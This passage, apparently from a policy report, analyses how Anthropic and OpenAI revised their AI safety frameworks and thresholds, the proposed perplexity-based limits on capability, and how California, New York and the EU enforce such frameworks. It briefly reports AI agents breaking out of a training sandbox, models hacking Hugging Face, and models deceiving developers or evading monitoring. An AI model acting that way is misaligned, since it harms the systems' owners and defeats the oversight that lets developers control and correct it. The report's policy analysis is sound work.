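- It still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.
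- If it believes that only collective action can solve the problem, it should push harder for regulation.

The hardest complaint to answer is that companies won't make promises they could easily keep. Competition may explain why a company won't pause alone, but it doesn't explain why the company can't guarantee a minimum number of safety staff.

### Cheaper to declare

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic believed that its old policy had discouraged it from declaring that a threshold had been reached, because a high one could lead to very expensive safeguards or even a pause. In terms of the example above, Anthropic cut the $3 billion cost of a finding to make it easier to make the finding honestly.

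Later events fit this argument. In November 2026, nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic declared that it had met the automated-research threshold. Under version 2, it would probably have needed ASL-4 security, a standard it had never clearly defined, or faced a pause. Under version 3, the declaration led to security projects, monitoring and more reporting. Anthropic might have found the same declaration much harder to make if it could have led to a pause.

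A critic can accept all of this and draw the opposite conclusion, because a company that declares a threshold only after removing its most burdensome consequence gives the public a more accurate warning but less protection. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how others respond to the warning. Anthropic hoped its reports would help persuade governments and competitors to act, so the case for version 3 is much weaker if none of them do.

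### Later changes to the wording

Anthropic amended version 3 four times between April and July 2026. The April amendment clarified the automated-research threshold. Version 3.0 had referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of AI progress or only doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic said it meant the pace of progress.

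On the reading Anthropic rejected, it would have met the threshold by the autumn, when its staff were estimating in informal polls that AI had made them about twelve times as productive. That holds even if they were exaggerating greatly. On the reading it chose, METR and Anthropic spent months arguing about whether a figure was just above or just below two.

Anthropic did not necessarily choose the wording to avoid the threshold, since it made the change in April, well before the polls and METR's assessment. It also said then that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate, which takes nothing away from the public but doesn't commit the company to anything.

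In July, Anthropic made the threshold even harder to reach. The April text required double the rate of progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. The July text also required double the fastest rate it had sustained without such help. Four months later, Anthropic declared that it had met the harder version, which is difficult to reconcile with the suspicion that it was raising the threshold as it got closer in order to avoid the label.

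In May, Anthropic revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern", which could mean a stricter threshold or a looser one. Anthropic publishes a redline, a marked-up copy of the old text, with most of its smaller amendments, so a specialist can check the wording. But the redline doesn't show whether any model was close to the old threshold at the time.

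Some amendments have tightened Anthropic's policy. In March 2025, the company added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programs. In April 2026, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews. Anthropic therefore does not appear to have used amendments only to escape its duties.

### OpenAI's April 2025 changes

OpenAI made a similar mix of changes when it rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It cut the risk levels from four to two, High and Critical, and tied each more clearly to safeguards. Fortune reported that some safety researchers welcomed the clearer categories, but others objected to what OpenAI had removed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized the company for no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose. Such training can bring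 out abilities that ordinary tests miss.

OpenAI also removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks. In the first version of the framework, a model reached Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its new definition of severe harm, and that society would have to deal with the problem by other means. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, called this argument "entirely unpersuasive", accepting that society had to respond to persuasive AI but not that this relieved OpenAI of its own responsibility.

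On the charitable reading, OpenAI wanted a short list of catastrophic dangers it could measure, and moved the others elsewhere. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives some support for this, since it lists "harmful manipulation" as a risk, with influence operations and election interference as examples. On the critical reading, OpenAI removed a threshold that its main product was likely to approach, since a chatbot that is pleasant and convincing is also good at persuasion. Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold to its own framework five months later, so a policy of this kind can evidently cover the danger.

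Coggins, Saeri and colleagues judged the whole document more harshly in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025). Their title is true in the strict sense that OpenAI can interpret or change every safeguard in the framework. But the framework can still have an effect, since OpenAI did restrict Astra after rating it Critical.

### Clauses about competitors

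The most contested addition of April 2025 allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it will do so only if it rigorously confirms that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledges the adjustment, judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, was among the critics.

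The argument for the clause is that a safeguard achieves little if anyone can get the same dangerous help from a rival. Suppose OpenAI and two rivals each block 95% of requests for help with a type of weapon, and one rival then releases a model that blocks only 60%. A determined attacker will use that model, so OpenAI's strict filters inconvenience its customers while protecting the public very little.

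Companies could weaken their safeguards in response to one another. OpenAI could lower its own figure to 70% and still be more protective than the careless company. The third company, if it had a similar clause, could then cite both to justify lowering its own. Every company would have met its own conditions, and an attacker would have three poorly protected models to choose from instead of one. The requirement to announce each adjustment would slow this, and the condition about overall risk should stop it, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition.

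Anthropic reversed its approach in 2026. Under version 2, it promised strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless. Under version 3, as Williams and Freund explain, it starts with weaker promises and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two designs could lead to the same safeguards, but Anthropic had to justify lowering its standards under version 2, whereas under version 3 it can keep its weaker promises until there is strong evidence about its competitors.

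Anthropic admits that it often won't know enough about other companies to tell whether its promises apply. The promises also give it an incentive to reach particular conclusions about those companies. Anthropic must delay if it is clearly ahead, so it benefits from finding that a competitor is close behind. It must also match competitors that can show their models are safe, which gives it a reason to doubt their evidence.

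Under another clause, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better than Anthropic's own and Anthropic could match it at similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. Williams and Freund want other companies to copy this clause. It gives a company that invents a good safeguard some reason to publish it.

### A shared limit measured by perplexity

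Limits that bound every leading company would remove much of the problem, because no company would fall behind by respecting them. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed such limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers could raise the limits over time, but would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

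They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gives each correct next token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely options. Researchers usually use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Lower is better for both.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that AI's surprising new abilities mostly come from better prediction. He expects further "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity falls to about 0.68–0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. He proposed that developers agree not to cross a limit until they have a new way to monitor AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's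 written reasoning.

A number like this would leave a company much less room for interpretation than a phrase such as "significantly help", but the companies would first have to agree on how to calculate it. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of one in sixteen. If the word is one token for the first model, that model's perplexity is 16. If it is two tokens for the second, each with a probability of one in four, the second model's perplexity is 4, so it looks far more capable although the two predictions are equally good.

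A naive limit would therefore have made Anthropic appear closer to it than OpenAI. OpenAI staff quickly replied that they were not making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. It probably is easy, since researchers can measure loss per character instead of per token.

On December 4, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, though he praised OpenAI for publishing its figures and released Anthropic's own. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the drawbacks in detail.

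Loss measures only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. It doesn't measure reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

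Companies could also game the measure. Kaplan argues that a developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. Zach Stein-Perlman made the same objection in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberately sabotaging the score would be easy, but thought most other measures would be easier to game.

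Companies normally want a model to score well and have spent years learning how to achieve that, but near a limit they would want it to score slightly badly. An outside tester could look for models that predict text poorly but do suspiciously well at everything else, though a new training method might produce the same pattern without any manipulation.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also raised the problem that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Progress might jump once the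 limit rose.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved over time at 52% of the pace of the best models (95% confidence interval 35–75%). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure the result would apply to those companies, particularly if a cap led them to put all their effort into the later stages of training.

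Incentives don't easily explain either company's position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's figures as showing little change in pretraining from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then a huge improvement up to GPT-6.2 and a further one in an unreleased model. On that reading, OpenAI was proposing to limit something it had recently become much better at. Kaplan's objections would keep pretraining from being the only target of limits, but he didn't use them to argue against limits. He wants developers to track loss along with the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

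The proposal is still very incomplete. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) dismisses the post as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That fairly describes what OpenAI has agreed to so far. But OpenAI gave competitors useful information about its progress by publishing its loss figures, and Anthropic responded within two weeks by publishing its own.

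### How to tell learning from retreat

Anthropic says in its policy that it will try to avoid making the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". A similar promise would matter more for thresholds, but Anthropic doesn't make one.

Dated internal records would be the best evidence about past changes. Records showing that Anthropic's security team had argued for the insider exclusion months before Claude Opus 4 was ready would make the learning explanation much stronger. If the idea first came up in the week when someone checked the controls against the standard, the change would look like retreat. For OpenAI's decision about persuasion, the important records would show how its unreleased models were scoring at the time. Anthropic already commissions a roughly annual outside review of whether it follows its procedures, and could let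 the reviewer examine the history of each amendment.

Companies could make future changes easier to judge by applying the old text to any model already in training. Anthropic would then have had to protect Claude Opus 4 against sophisticated insiders or admit that it couldn't, and the narrower standard would have started with the next model. If the old rule was mistaken, the company could publish its finding under both versions and explain the difference. An honest company would only have to write one awkward paragraph, while a company retreating from its commitments would lose most of the benefit of changing the rule.

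A company's willingness to lose money is also informative. Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. If a month's delay cost $1 billion, a figure invented for illustration, six weeks would cost about $1.4 billion. Constantin reports that in September OpenAI temporarily stopped work on its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent broke out of its training sandbox.

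These delays are evidence against the view that the companies will always put revenue first. They are weaker evidence about thresholds, because neither company has attributed its delay to a threshold. A better test would be whether a company keeps a threshold unchanged while it holds up the release of a finished model and a competitor launches first.

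## Whether the law makes a company keep to its thresholds

Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large AI developers that don't follow their own safety frameworks. The state doesn't tell them where to set the thresholds in those frameworks, and it does not seem to have fined anyone yet. The European Union can impose much larger fines and can question the thresholds. Under other laws, a company's capability levels matter mainly when the company says something false about them.

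### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and that had revenue, counting affiliates, above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The operations include those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

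Each of these companies must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework has to cover, among other things, how the company defines its capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk but lets each company set its own capability thresholds. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Two companies could both comply even if one adds safeguards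 when its model first gives useful help to a biology student and the other waits until its model can guide someone with no training through every step.

A company can also change its framework at any time without anyone's approval. If the change is material, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, so it could apparently lower a threshold and release a model before explaining the change. Version 2 of Anthropic's RSP was stricter, because it required the company to publish a new text before it took effect. The act doesn't define "material". Anthropic called its 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders a minor revision, and if it made a similar change today, the attorney general might have to prove that the change was material before Anthropic was required to publish a justification.

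Whether the law binds a company to its thresholds also depends on which document counts as its framework. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and described the RSP as its voluntary policy. The act defines a framework broadly enough that a court might count both, but a company with two documents can argue that only the one it wrote for the law is binding.

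The act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a company's compliance with its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years, so the attorney general could later compare a reassuring public summary with the original.

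Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million. In June, PitchBook cited annualized revenue of $47 billion for Anthropic, which is about $1 million every eleven minutes. The total penalty would be higher if a court counted each day or each model as a separate violation, but the act has no rule for counting violations.

Lawmakers had considered a stronger version. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. A California State Assembly committee noted that lawmakers had also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030. Without auditors, the state relies heavily on employees to tell it about breaches. The act protects staff who work on these risks if they report a violation to the attorney general, and lets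 them sue an employer that retaliates.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend the general approach. They describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policies, since companies hold much of the expertise and lawmakers who act too early may entrench bad rules. On that view, even a weak published threshold gives the state useful information. They also think SB 53 shouldn't be the final policy, and that California will need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

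### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came in February 2026, weeks after the law took effect, when the Midas Project complained that GPT-5.3-Codex was missing safeguards. OpenAI responded that an ambiguously worded rule in its framework applied only to models with long-range autonomy.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and expert judgment. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked such autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for working independently. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and thought the rule was clear.

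SB 53's good-faith exception covers only statements, so an honest misreading of the framework might excuse OpenAI for saying that it had complied but wouldn't excuse a failure to comply. A judge, rather than OpenAI, would have the final say on what the framework meant. OpenAI clarified the rule in the model's system card. If that clarification materially changed the framework, OpenAI also had to publish the modified framework with a justification.

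OpenAI would still have a reasonable defense. A judge might hesitate to penalize it for adopting one reading of an unclear sentence, especially since Irregular had found that the model failed every long attack scenario. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Ten months later, it does not seem to have announced any finding, so the public can't tell whether it rejected the complaint or never pursued it.

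### Enforcement after the Hugging Face hack

According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, California concluded that when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, the incident fell below SB 53's threshold for mandatory reports. Unlike a capability threshold, which concerns what a model could do, this threshold concerns harm that has already happened. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and materially increases catastrophic risk. Lawmakers had narrowed some of these categories to cover only incidents that caused harm.

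OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, then asked for the law to be made stricter. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted it to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, as well as stronger cybersecurity. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said the new duties might protect the public and create a "moat" against smaller competitors that can't easily afford them.

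Attorneys general relied on older laws instead. On August 3, the attorneys general of fifteen states warned OpenAI in a letter that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, among other laws (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They told it to preserve its records and to stop internal tests that prompt models to carry out advanced attacks. OpenAI uses tests like these to find out whether a model has reached its High or Critical safety threshold, so stopping them would leave it with less evidence for imposing its own safeguards.

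Alabama announced a subpoena three weeks later. California served one at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued in November. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. It also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026) and of obstructing the investigation by withholding details of other incidents (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). None of these allegations has been proved in court.

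The allegations in these accounts don't depend on whether OpenAI followed its framework. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as health or safety, and a court can order the defendant to stop it or pay to fix it. In 2019, three companies agreed to pay $305 million to settle a California nuisance case over lead paint. A nuisance claim could therefore cost OpenAI much more than an SB 53 penalty.

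OpenAI's thresholds may still matter as evidence. The state argues that the company tested models "it knew to be dangerous", and a High rating is a written record of what the company believed. If courts use ratings in this way, companies will have a legal reason to prepare better safeguards, but also to avoid giving models high ratings.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it much closer to SB 53. According to Davis Polk, the Act requires large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendments adopted California's revenue test of $500 million. The amendments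 also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Like California, New York lets companies set their own thresholds. The main difference is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes. If its authority extends far enough, the office might eventually require companies to define their thresholds more precisely.

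Illinois has enacted a similar law. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the Illinois law also requires large developers to undergo independent audits. An auditor could have examined OpenAI's evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex without waiting for a complaint from an outside group.

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the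 act and show in some other way that they do.

Signatories to the Code must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They must explain which safeguards each tier requires and why the remaining risk is acceptable, and may go ahead with a model only if that risk is acceptable. Every signatory must address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework but must still address manipulation under the Code.

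Companies still choose the tiers under the Code, but they must give the European Commission's AI Office their framework and a report on each model. The office can challenge a tier that is too high or a safeguard that is too weak. California's attorney general has no comparable power over a threshold that a company has honestly published and followed.

| Law | Who sets the thresholds | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
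|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The company | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since January |
| New York's RAISE Act | The company, subject to any state rules | State attorney general and Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | The company, subject to challenge by the AI Office | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission able to fine since August 2 |

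For a company with revenue of $47 billion, a 3% fine would be about $1.4 billion. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. But by early December it had held its enforcement powers for only four months, and it does not seem to have fined a developer for departing from its own framework. EU investigations of large technology companies often take years, so the lack of a fine so far is weak evidence of how strict the Commission will be.

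### Why a published policy is rarely a contract

A member of the public usually can't sue an AI company for breaking its safety framework. A contract normally requires an offer, an acceptance and something of value from each side. A framework describes how the company intends to behave, and the reader promises nothing in return. The company also keeps the right to change the text, which makes it hard to argue that it bound itself to anyone.

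American courts sometimes enforce a promise without a contract if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss. An engineer who turned down a better-paid job because of Anthropic's promise to pause would have a stronger claim than most people. But Anthropic could reply that the policy openly allowed amendments. If the engineer still won, a court would be more likely to award lost wages than to order a pause.

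Companies can choose to make a threshold binding by contract. A bank or government department could require a supplier to follow a specific version of the supplier's framework, and could reserve the right to cancel if the supplier weakens it. The buyer could then enforce the promise, but the people the safeguards protect still couldn't.

A regulator can also bargain for commitments. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, California's attorney general used his authority over charitable assets to obtain concessions. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) states that these ensure "safety will be prioritized". OpenAI had a strong reason to agree because it needed to complete the restructuring. However, a general commitment to prioritize safety is much harder to enforce than a requirement to apply a specific safeguard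 at a specific threshold.

### False statements to customers and investors

Consumer-protection law applies to what a company tells the public. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, and every state has a similar law. In California, private individuals can also sue if they lost money or property because of the deception.

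The FTC has long used this power against companies that break their own privacy policies, which are also voluntary and seldom read by customers. In 2012, it finalized a settlement with Facebook over broken privacy promises. It later accused Facebook of violating the resulting order, and the company agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion. The FTC could enforce a safety framework in the same way, first by bringing a deception case and then by seeking much larger penalties if the company violated the resulting order.

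The outcome would depend on what the company had said. A court can test a factual statement such as "This model has ASL-3 protections", but "Safety is our priority" is probably too vague to be false. A promise about the future is harder to classify, because a company can make it sincerely and later change its mind. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was dropping its implied promise to pause, so a critic would need to show that the company had misled people while the promise was still in place.

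Securities law is much stricter about a share prospectus. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue if the registration statement contained a materially false statement or was misleading because it left out a fact. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Directors and the banks that manage the sale can also be liable, though they have a defense if they investigated with reasonable care.

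Suppose Anthropic sells 825 million shares at $74 each, the middle of its expected range, and the price falls to, say, $60 when investors learn that the company had misdescribed its safeguards. Investors would lose $14 a share, or $11.55 billion in total. Anthropic could reduce the damages by proving that something else caused part of the fall, but they would still be thousands of times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

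Investors can also bring a securities claim over a false blog post under a different rule, Rule 10b-5. They would have to show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly, that the statement was connected with buying or selling securities, and that it caused their loss. A customer who owns no shares couldn't use either rule.

The difference probably helps explain why Anthropic revised its description of the automated-research threshold so carefully in successive versions of its prospectus. Courts have sometimes found it misleading to warn that an event may happen when it already has. A company's determination about a threshold is partly a matter of opinion, but the company can be liable for stating an opinion it doesn't hold, or for leaving out facts when the omission makes the opinion misleading.

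Securities law protects investors' money but doesn't require a company to keep to its thresholds. If Anthropic told investors plainly that it had abandoned a safeguard, and its share price rose because the next model would launch sooner, shareholders would have nothing to sue over. Someone the safeguard might have protected would need a claim under some other law.

### Whether enforcement rewards weaker promises

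A law that punishes companies for breaking rules they wrote themselves may encourage them to write weaker rules. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models with the same safeguards. The first had promised to test for sabotage before release but skipped the test, while the second had promised only "appropriate" safeguards. California could fine the first company but would struggle to prove that the second had broken its own rules.

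A fairly specific rule exposed OpenAI to the Midas Project's complaint, and the company's lawyers could most easily prevent the next complaint by making the rule vaguer. The founder of the Midas Project made a related point to Nolan, describing SB 53's requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". Privacy policies are a discouraging precedent, since many companies responded to the risk of enforcement by writing long, permissive policies and promising customers very little.

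A $1 million penalty may be too small to influence how a company drafts its framework, but then it is also too small to make the company delay a valuable launch. If companies fear a reputation for breaking a safety law more than they fear the fine, the law could still affect their launch decisions, but the same fear would give them some reason to write their frameworks cautiously.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Publishing a framework also makes it harder to weaken quietly, since competitors, journalists and employees can compare versions. But it doesn't stop a company from weakening its framework openly, as Anthropic did when it weakened its promise to pause and accepted the criticism.

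The best answer to this objection is to set minimum requirements for the company's own rules. The EU Code does this by listing risks that every signatory must address and by letting the AI Office question the tiers. A signatory gains less from vague wording because a vague tier may itself break the Code. SB 53 sets a minimum only for the subjects a framework must cover, so the objection applies more strongly to it. California could reduce the problem without choosing any thresholds by requiring companies that change their frameworks to apply the old version to models already in training.

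### Pending bills

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the laws in California, New York and Illinois, and describes an emerging consensus on requiring companies to publish and implement safety frameworks. If more states adopted this rule, more attorneys general could act on a breach, but the company would still choose the threshold.

California's attorney general and a state senator have introduced a bill to slow down AI development with "speed limits", according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). If the state defined the limits, a company could no longer avoid them by amending its own policy. The state would then have to measure the speed of AI progress well enough to enforce a limit on it, the same problem that METR and Anthropic had with the automated-research threshold.

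The federal government may try to override state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge those that they consider obstacles to a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the agencies would have to win in court or Congress would have to pass a law. California's SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could end the state's requirement that companies follow their frameworks and put nothing in its place.
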